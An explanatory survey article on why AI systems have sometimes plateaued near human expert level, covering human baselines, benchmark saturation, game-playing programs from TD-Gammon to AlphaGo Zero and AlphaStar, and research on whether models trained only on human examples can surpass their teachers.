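# Domains where AI stalled near human expert level, and why

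## What counts as a stall near expert level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now far outperforms people on many tasks. Chess programs, for example, passed the best human players in the 2000s and kept improving. In other fields, performance seems to have risen quickly, come close to that of trained specialists, and then stayed there for years. The best-documented cases are reading medical images, translating, recognizing pictures and speech, and playing games that programs learned from records of human play.

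Whether those curves flattened depends on how "expert level" is defined and on what stopped rising. Published comparisons often specify neither.

### The rungs of the human range

Human performance on a task ranges from that of a beginner, who knows little beyond the rules, to that of the best living person. Between them are trained people, who have practised enough to do the task competently, and above those, experts, who are practising specialists. Expert level is the performance that experts typically reach. Pooled experts, meaning several specialists who combine their answers, are a further yardstick and often outperform each of their members.

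Whether a model counts as above human level can depend on which humans it is compared with. FrontierMath is a test of 300 hard math problems, some difficult even for Fields medalists. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists, in eight teams, spent four and a half hours on 23 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of them, which was above the average team's 19%, below the best team's score of about 26%, and well below the 35% that at least one team solved.

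All of these yardsticks are flawed. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, which lowers the average, and pooling gives the humans eight attempts at a problem where the model had one. Epoch AI put the most informative human figure for the full test somewhere between 30% and 50%. Newer models have far exceeded these 2025 scores, but the human figure is still ambiguous.

Scores can differ even between groups with similar expertise. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores for a 2026 scale of AI capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. A program that scores 75% would beat the second group but not the first. Most groups on the Lab's scale are based on two to four such scores.

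*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines the rungs by percentile instead. A system is "competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. If those adults are themselves specialists, the 90th percentile is well above the typical specialist, so "expert level" can mean quite different things in two studies. Fuller reporting of human baselines would help. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, a developer that cites a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them.

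### How the systems learn, and how researchers score them

Most of the systems in these cases learned from examples with labels, which are usually answers that a person attached beforehand. For each example, the program produces an answer, and a training procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the label a little more likely next time. The program therefore learns to predict the labels, even where they differ from the ground truth. If a radiologist labelled an X-ray as showing no tumour and a biopsy later found one, training still pushes the program towards "no tumour".

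Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. The program learns to reproduce what a person did in a given situation, such as the move a strong player chose or the sentence a translator wrote. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a score instead of copying a model answer, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score may come from outcome feedback, meaning what actually happened, such as a game won, a proof checked or a storm's real path. It may also come from people who rate the program's output, in which case it still depends on human judgement. Developers often combine the methods. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II from the AI company DeepMind, began with replays of human matches and then played against versions of itself, as Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* describes.

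A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key and a scoring rule. A parity claim is a developer's published statement that their system equals human experts on a named test. People usually produce the answer key as well as the training data, so their mistakes can affect both training and scoring.

### Stalls in skill, in score and in use

A stall is a period of several years in which the best system stays near or below expert level although work on the task continues. In a stall of skill, the system gets no better at the task. In a stall of the measured score, the benchmark score stops rising, whether or not the skill improves. In a stall in use, the system is good enough, but hospitals or firms do not adopt it or cannot make it work on their premises.

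A flat score curve alone does not show that AI has stalled. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) name three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the highest value the test allows. They also sorted 1,079 score curves from computer vision and language processing by shape. Of these, 460 resembled steady growth, 378 rose early and flattened, and 241 stayed roughly flat before rising sharply. The sorting did not account for human expert performance, so it cannot show how many curves stalled near expert level. But the last group suggests that a flat stretch is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

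Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, draw a further line. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have become statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the test's ceiling. If the models are merely indistinguishable, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new method may yet pull them apart. Reaching human level is neither of these, because models can go on separating above it. To measure the crowding at the top, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the statistical error of that gap:

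R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the top five models are in effect tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. Nearly half of 60 language benchmarks had saturated by this index, but that count depends on how the error is computed. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating, the error is computed as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, this gives an S of about 0.8, which is classed as high saturation. With the full 10,000 in the formula, S is practically zero. Using the full number of questions for the paper's own data barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a plateau at a low score can get a similar S to one at a high score.

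AI can stall in use for reasons other than a lack of skill. US regulators cleared the first AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in 2018. According to the trade journal Retinal Physician, a system in a later study in Thailand matched retina specialists during live screening, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of the images as too poor to read, and bad lighting and weak internet connections disrupted the clinics. Problems of use and skill are hard to separate here, because a test that leaves out the rejected images overstates the system's skill by measuring it only on good photographs.

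### How long machines took to cross the human range

A system can spend decades inside the human range without stalling, simply because the range is wide. How wide is a matter of dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended the view that the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is a sliver of the whole scale of intelligence, which suggests that machines would cross it fast. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues the reverse from the record of particular skills. In October 2020 the same research group published a set of short histories, and AI Impacts (2020) gives these crossing times:

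| Task | Lower rung | Upper rung | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best player, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet pictures | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

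The chess figure uses the best scale, the Elo rating, which players gain or lose by results against rated opponents. Even so, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point, a program rated around 800 in 1957, from a book that gives no source for it. The end point depends on the criterion. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating exceeded the highest human rating until 2006. Chess programs have probably also raised the human record, since today's best players study with them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for any definition of human level, since people with better tools become more capable.

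The evidence for draughts is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts conflicted. It infers beginner-level play partly from a 1956 demonstration after which IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points. The program Chinook later drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so calling it superhuman in 1994 is generous.

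Grace (2020) acknowledges in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the early Go ranks are informed guesses by a programmer and a Go wiki, because the first programs did not enter tournaments. The 2017 date is firmer because a program beat the top-ranked player that year. The StarCraft estimates are less certain at both ends of the range. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) bases the beginner level on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the upper level on wins over one strong professional. The two levels also come from different games, the 1998 original and its sequel, StarCraft II.

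ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and the task is to name the right category within five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained human level at 81% correct, the median score of five staff and friends, and the trained level at the score of the better of two practised annotators. Since hardly anyone sorts such pictures for a living, nobody knows what a gifted specialist could do. AI may have crossed this range in only three years because the range was narrow. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, used the same contest but defined the levels differently. It puts beginner level in 2013, average human level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017, whereas the 2015 results already count as superhuman by AI Impacts' measure.

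So the durations are accurate to within a decade at best, and nearly all of them come from games. We can also learn little from them about progress just below the top. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children with a heavy handicap to beating a world champion, but only six months to get there from never having won a professional game. A slow crossing of the human range therefore need not include a stall near expert level. The closest case to a stall among these histories is in medicine. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated readers of retinal images started just below specialists and took about ten years to match them, although the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart.

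### Candidate explanations

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, because machine speed, memory and the number of copies all grow with computing power. Their argument is about AI in general, especially large collectives of AI systems, so one kind of system, trained on one kind of data and measured by one test, could still stay at expert level for years. Three explanations for such cases are worth testing.

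One possible explanation for a stall is the human-data ceiling, the hypothesis that a system trained on human examples cannot do better than the people who produced them. It gains support if programs stop improving near the skill level of those people, then improve again once outcome feedback replaces imitation. A program that learned only from human examples but outperformed everyone who produced them, as measured against the ground truth, would refute the strict version.

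Another possible cause is label noise, meaning random errors in the labels or mistakes that the labellers share. To test whether these errors are holding a system back, researchers can retrain the same system on corrected labels and see whether it agrees better with biopsies or other ground truth. If nothing changes, the labels were not the main obstacle.

According to the evaluation-limit explanation, AI appears to stall because the test cannot measure performance above that of the people who wrote or judge its answers. One cause is a shortage of hard questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a question's power to distinguish between systems is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, z is the degree to which developers or their models have already met the question, and φ is a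 curve that peaks where difficulty equals capability. As c rises, easy questions stop helping to distinguish between systems. Another cause is a faulty answer key, which marks a better-than-expert answer wrong. The explanation is more plausible if systems that tie on the old test score differently on a harder one or against real outcomes, and less plausible if scores level off just as much on a test that can measure performance well above expert level.

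These causes can occur together and hide one another. For example, if the training labels and the answer key contain the same mistake, a system that repeats it is scored as correct.

Other possible explanations for a stall do not involve human teachers or examiners. Some tasks contain irreducible uncertainty. If a scan does not hold the information that decides the diagnosis, no reader can extract it, so better labels, outcome feedback and more computing power should not help. A system may also handle common inputs well but keep failing on rare ones, of which it has seen few examples. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports something like this for a 2016 ImageNet system, whose outright misclassifications were mostly of irregular pictures, with motion blur or distorted light. If rarity is the cause, adding examples of the unusual cases should reduce the errors.

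Finally, researchers may move on to other problems once someone has declared parity. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues catalogued had results from three or more points in time, so neglect is common even without a parity claim. If the number of serious attempts dropped at about the time the curve flattened, the case is not a stall, because a stall requires that people were still trying.

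## Why did programs that learned from human games stop below the best players?

Games are the cleanest test of whether learning from human data limits how good a program can get, because the rules determine who wins and no expert has to judge the result. In backgammon, Go and StarCraft, researchers have also trained some programs on human play and similar ones on the results of their own games, so comparing them shows how much the source of feedback matters.

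### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote two backgammon programs using neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The first, Neurogammon, learned from experts' moves in recorded games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The second, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play, playing both sides of every game. Its network estimated each side's chance of winning from the current position. After each move, a training rule adjusted the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game, it brought the last estimate closer to the actual result. Over many games, the results influenced the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

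The best evidence comes from a backgammon experiment in which only the training differed. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro gave two sets of networks the same bare description of the board. One set learned from over 15,000 positions labelled with experts' choices, and the other from up to 200,000 games of self-play. Both were tested against Gammontool, a program that beginners beat about 40% of the time, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. The best expert-trained network won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, and the best self-taught one won 66.2%. In 10,000 games between these two, the self-taught network won 55%.

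The expert-trained network stopped at an intermediate level, far below the experts it copied, so their skill was not what limited it. Tesauro suggests that because experts like slow, blocking positions, copying them led the network into complicated situations that it could not evaluate. The self-taught network tended to run and attack, and it practised on the positions that this style produced. Quantity may also have mattered, since the self-taught network's 200,000 games contained something like ten million positions.

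Human knowledge still helped when Tesauro supplied it as hand-made features, such as measures of how strong a blockade is. Neurogammon had these features and matched the best self-taught network without them. When Tesauro gave the same features to a self-taught network, it won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon.

That network became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three world-class players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, so this is only evidence that the program was roughly equal to the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then one of the ten highest-rated players, considered its positional judgement far better than his own.

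TD-Gammon also exposed a mistake that nearly all experts shared. For about thirty years they had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two rearmost pieces. After Robertie published its analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and slotting virtually disappeared. A network trained on expert games from the 1980s would have learned to slot, and more such games would only have reinforced the habit. The idea that human data sets a ceiling is most plausible in cases like this. Poker has a similar case. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with unusually large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time.

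### Go and the self-play loop

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, did more than imitate human players. One of its networks learned to predict human moves and then improved through self-play. Another learned from self-play games to predict the winner, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

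AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating a loop described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. For a given position, a single network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The program then explores 1,600 continuations, at each step following the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate for the positions that the move has led to so far, and U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. When the search ends, the program converts the number of visits to each move into new probabilities, π, which usually represent much stronger play than p.

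The program picks its move according to π and continues until the game is over, when the rules give the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted winner towards the real one, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A new version of the network replaces the current best in generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against it. The stronger network improves the search, which then produces better targets for the next round.

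The researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games, using the same formula. Here π was the move the person played, and z was the result of the game. These targets stayed fixed, whereas the self-play targets improved along with the network. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, the self-play version outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

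This is strong evidence that self-play goes further than imitation, but it does not show how strong a program can get by imitation alone. The human games came from amateurs on an online Go server, so the network was not copying the best players. It also learned a little from the results of those games, and its player used search, so it was not purely imitating.

Silver and colleagues also rated the successive programs in a tournament, on an Elo scale where a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning:

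| Program | Source of training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Human games, then more self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Human games as a start, then Zero's loop | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

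The absence of human games explains only part of the gap of about 1,450 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. When the researchers trained old and new network designs on identical data in a separate test, one design change added over 600 points and another added around 600 more. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still surpassed every human player, so starting from human games does not limit a program to human level if it goes on to learn from results.

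### How far professionals are from the best play

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves. In positions from professional games, the move it rated highest matched the professional's 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger self-play network after forty days. But the smaller self-play network predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network.

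Gavin Leech argues in *A ceiling for human expertise* that top Go players make suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and agrees with top players on only roughly 50% of moves. Go has simple rules and quick, objective feedback, which should make it unusually easy for people to master, so Leech expects experts in messier fields to make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

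When a program disagrees with professionals, that is weak evidence that the professionals erred, because several moves in a Go position may be equally good, or so close that the choice makes no difference. Even the network trained to copy human moves disagreed with professionals on 46% of moves, which doesn't show that professionals are wrong 46% of the time. The self-play networks disagreed only three to five percentage points more often, so most of the disagreement with AlphaGo Zero could also be over moves of about equal strength.

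The researchers also took the 50% figure from the network alone, without search. On its own, the network is rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat the European champion and nearly 700 points below the one that beat Lee Sedol. The superhuman player is the network plus search, and it could agree with professionals more or less often. Leech also concedes, in the comments under the post, that the argument treats a game as a series of independent moves, although a move can be right as part of one plan and wrong as part of another.

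A better measure is how much expected score each move loses compared with the best one. Backgammon players estimate this with rollouts, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Tesauro gives an example from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where the world's highest-rated player made a move that three expert commentators approved. A TD-Gammon rollout estimated that the move lost nearly a tenth of a point. Most errors are smaller. In the earlier experiment, Tesauro found that the best move and its alternatives usually differed by 1% or less in expected outcome, so a player could choose the second-best move very often and still be close to perfect.

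Match results are better evidence that professional Go was far from the best possible play. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against professionals leaves little doubt, and AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Surprisingly, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, defeated the program KataGo in July. But Go players often use handicap stones to even out a match, so this win suggests a smaller gap only if neither side had a handicap.

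### StarCraft

StarCraft II shows the widest gap between a program and the players it imitated. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This imitation-only agent averaged a rating of 3,699 against people online, above 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the winners of those 16,000 games. By the rating system's formula, it would beat one of those winners in fewer than one game in 100,000.

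After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. That put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so up to 180 people could have ranked above it. AlphaStar reached the level of top players but did not show that it could beat the very best.

In backgammon and StarCraft, programs trained only to imitate human games did not come close to the best players they learned from, although some chess models have outplayed theirs. One likely reason is that small mistakes add up. A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions, and an agent that departs slightly from expert play soon reaches situations that never came up in the experts' games, so it has no examples of how to handle them. Tesauro gave a similar explanation for backgammon.

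But AlphaStar also needed human data. In a simplified test with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues rated agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. An agent that learned without any human data reached 149, an imitation-only agent 936, and an agent that combined reinforcement learning with full use of the human data 1,540. Without human data, an agent has trouble discovering new strategies. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it away from them. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile. Human replays gave the agent examples of such strategies, and a penalty for straying too far from human play kept it trying them.

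Plain self-play can also cycle between strategies without making progress, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The researchers countered this with a "league" of nearly 900 past and present agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

Other strategy games may not require human data or a league. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used neither to train an agent for Generals.io, a simpler real-time game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

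### Stalls that had nothing to do with human data

Chess programs surpassed the world champions while relying heavily on human knowledge. Programmers wrote the rules for evaluating a position by hand, often with advice from strong players, and the computer applied them to far more positions than a person can consider. A chess position has about 30 to 40 legal moves, few enough for a deep search. A program could evaluate each position more crudely than a grandmaster and still win, because it looked further ahead. Human knowledge therefore limits a program only if nothing else, such as search, adds to it.

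The limits of human data are a weaker explanation for Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, as Grace notes, and for most of the following decades no program learned from large collections of human games, so imitation cannot have held them back. A lack of self-play doesn't explain it either. Silver and colleagues describe two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned by playing themselves and remained weak amateurs. Programs that combined a newer kind of search with hand-made features later reached strong amateur level, still well below professionals.

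These programs lacked a good way to judge a position. Tesauro described the problem in 1995. In backgammon, a program that simply adds up the good and bad features of a position already plays better than a human beginner, and a network can build on that. A simple sum helps little in Go because the value of a stone depends on the stones around it. Tesauro also pointed out that dice expose a backgammon program to varied positions, whereas self-play in a game without chance can get stuck in a narrow range of them. AlphaGo Zero used a much deeper network to judge positions, and its designers added random noise to its choice of moves.

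Learning from human games helped end the stall in Go. Silver and Hassabis show a rating of about 1,900 for Crazy Stone, one of the stronger earlier programs, and over 3,100 for the first AlphaGo. A network trained to predict human moves contributed to that jump, along with self-play and far more computing power.

The board wargame Stratego shows that self-play can stall too. Each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with only 1,326 possible hands for a player in Texas hold'em poker. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play in 2022, after years of work that cost millions of dollars, but the best humans remained ahead. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history,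 with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him.

Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), so it had the same kind of feedback as DeepNash, and the improvement came from the method. Sokota and colleagues made large changes to the network early in training and small ones later, and matched them with a penalty that damped swings in strategy. They also trained a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program could search ahead from plausible guesses. Stratego programs had thus stalled in skill, and better algorithms ended the stall within about three years.

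Bridge still seems to be unsolved in 2026. In 2022, the company NukkAI announced that its program had beaten human champions. The AI researcher Noam Brown objected in Fortune (2022) that the program had skipped the bidding, which he called the hardest part, and had played against fixed computer opponents instead of adaptable people. Bidding is hard to learn through self-play because partners use it to exchange information, and two copies of a program can develop a private code that a human partner doesn't understand. Lack of effort may also be part of the explanation. Brown, who had helped to build Libratus, called bridge an unsolved challenge and said he was "not working on it".

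## Can a system trained only on human examples surpass the people who made them?

In StarCraft and in Tesauro's backgammon experiment, programs that only imitated people ended up well below them. The human-data ceiling is a stronger claim, since it says that no amount of imitation could take a system above its teachers. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Training rewards the system only for matching what people did.
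2. A system that matches them perfectly behaves exactly as they do.
3. Behaving exactly as they do brings the same results.

If all three hold, the system can at best match its best teacher. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes a common version of this argument for language models, in which a model can't be smarter than the smartest person who wrote any of its training text.

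### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this argument and then found a way around it. They call everyone who supplies training examples an expert, including weak chess players, so "teacher" is the clearer word here. Suppose there are k teachers. In a situation x, such as a chess position, teacher i makes choice y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A teacher picked at random supplies each training example, so the data follows the average of all the teachers:

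f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) measures how good each choice is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over the test situations. A trained system f̂ "transcends" its teachers if it earns more than the best of them:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Training minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the system gives less probability to what the teachers chose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the penalty is smallest when the system's probabilities, f̂, equal the teachers' average, f̄. If the teachers castle 60% of the time in some position, the system would also castle 60% of the time.

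Proposition 1 is that such a system never transcends. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, which means that a player who copies Anna half the time and Ben half the time earns the midpoint of their two scores. Therefore:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

Unless all the teachers are equally good, the perfect imitator is worse than the best one.

The way around this is to change how the system chooses after training. A trained model assigns a probability to every possible choice, and a setting called temperature, τ, determines how it picks from them:

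probability of choosing y = exp(q_y/τ) / Σ exp(q_y′/τ)

Here q_y is the model's score for y, and the sum runs over all the choices. Zhang and colleagues use the learned probabilities as scores. Language models in practice use the logarithms of those probabilities, so setting τ = 1 reproduces the probabilities exactly. In both versions, as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable choice, which amounts to a vote among the teachers where the most popular choice wins.

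By Proposition 2, the system transcends at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the most probable choice, the winner of the vote, scores higher than the best teacher.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe teachers for whom the vote works. In Proposition 3, there is a single teacher who plays perfectly except for random slips:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f\*(y|x)

Suppose a teacher picks at random from all the available choices with probability ρ and otherwise plays perfectly. Even if ρ is 0.9, the best choice is still the most probable, so a model trained on the teacher's choices can avoid the random errors by sampling at a low enough temperature.

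In Proposition 4, each teacher is perfect in one area and guesses at random in the others. With five teachers and ten possible answers, the teacher who knows the answer always gives it, and the other four spread their guesses evenly across all ten. The right answer therefore gets 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/10) = 28% of the probability, and each wrong one gets 8%. If the test covers at least two areas, the system outperforms every teacher.

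### When the vote fails

Suppose that chess players find the right move 60% of the time in every position and spread the other 40% evenly over ten bad moves. A model that imitates them exactly is also right 60% of the time. When sampled at near-zero temperature, the model plays the right move every time, because that move has a probability of 60% and each bad move has only 4%.

Now suppose the players tend to make the same mistake. If it drew 40% of their choices in every position, it would still lose the vote, but real mistakes cluster in hard positions. Suppose the players are right 80% of the time in the easier half of positions and 40% of the time in the harder half, where their other choices all go to the same wrong move. They are still right 60% of the time overall, but the vote is right in every easy position and wrong in every hard one. The system therefore scores 50%, worse than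 the people it learned from.

Adding more players with the same habit, such as slotting in backgammon, would not help, and the same is true of votes over labels.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the online chess server Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training included no board or rules and did not favour the winner's moves. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, losing any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

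At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, although another passage in the paper gives roughly 1450 for the first network. A lead of 450 to 500 points over a 1000-rated opponent corresponds to an expected score of about 93% to 95%. As the theory predicts, both networks surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. Game results measure playing strength directly, so this refutes the strict claim that a system trained only on human examples cannot surpass the people who made them.

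To find where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the moves the weaker network played at low temperature with moves it would have sampled at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The improvement seems to have come more from avoiding a few serious blunders than from playing slightly better throughout.

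The network trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players may make fewer random mistakes and share more of their remaining ones, which leaves little for the vote to correct.

To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. This fits the explanation but only weakly supports it. Most positions after move 16 occur only once, so the measure largely misses the middle of the game. It also counts all variation in moves, including between equally good ones, rather than only variation in mistakes. Alternatively, a small network playing from notation alone may be unable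 to get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever data it is trained on. That would explain why two networks trained on games by quite different players reached about the same level. Training a larger network on the same games would test this.

Zhang and colleagues do not regard removing errors as evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

### Selecting and combining what people know

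*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a system can outperform the people it learned from. The first is voting, which the paper calls denoising. In the second, selection, the system relies on different people for different subjects. In the third, generalization, it combines what several people know into an answer that none of them had.

Selection works because people tend to write about what they know. Proposition 1 assumes that all teachers are equally likely to supply each example. Without that assumption, even a perfect imitator can beat its best teacher. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's would both score 50% on a test split evenly between the fields. But if each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, the imitator would score (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1)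 = 82%.

For two teachers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator can outperform both only if:

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x(f_a) is how well person a does on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from person a. In other words, people who know more about a question must also tend to write more about it.

The researchers tested all three routes in an invented world. They took a network of facts based on Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts. They then trained small language models on simple sentences these experts generated.

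| Route | What each simulated expert knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 20% of the facts, with random false beliefs about the rest | Over 80% correct with 100 experts |
| Selection | 1% or 10% of the facts, and wrote mostly about those | Nearly 100% correct with enough experts |
| Generalization | One cluster of related facts | 34% correct on questions that required two experts' facts |

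In the denoising test, accuracy at a temperature of 1 stayed close to the experts' 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts. The experts' errors were random by design, which is the best case for voting.

The generalization questions required combining two facts that different experts knew. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, for example, the model needed the birthplace from one expert and the capital from another. The model answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly, so it had both facts, but it usually failed to connect them. Guessing from simple patterns, such as which answers are common, scores 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into selection. These scores come from a model with one billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the largest systems can do.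 The framework also leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one of them

The ceiling argument also depends on the assumption that predicting people's words takes no more ability than writing them. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) rejects this. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor each product to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists can read off the results of an experiment, while a model that predicts their results section has to work out what happened. Yudkowsky also argues that an actress who can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make is not necessarily as error-prone as that person.

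*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws behind its motion. Training a model to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would reward any progress it made towards those laws.

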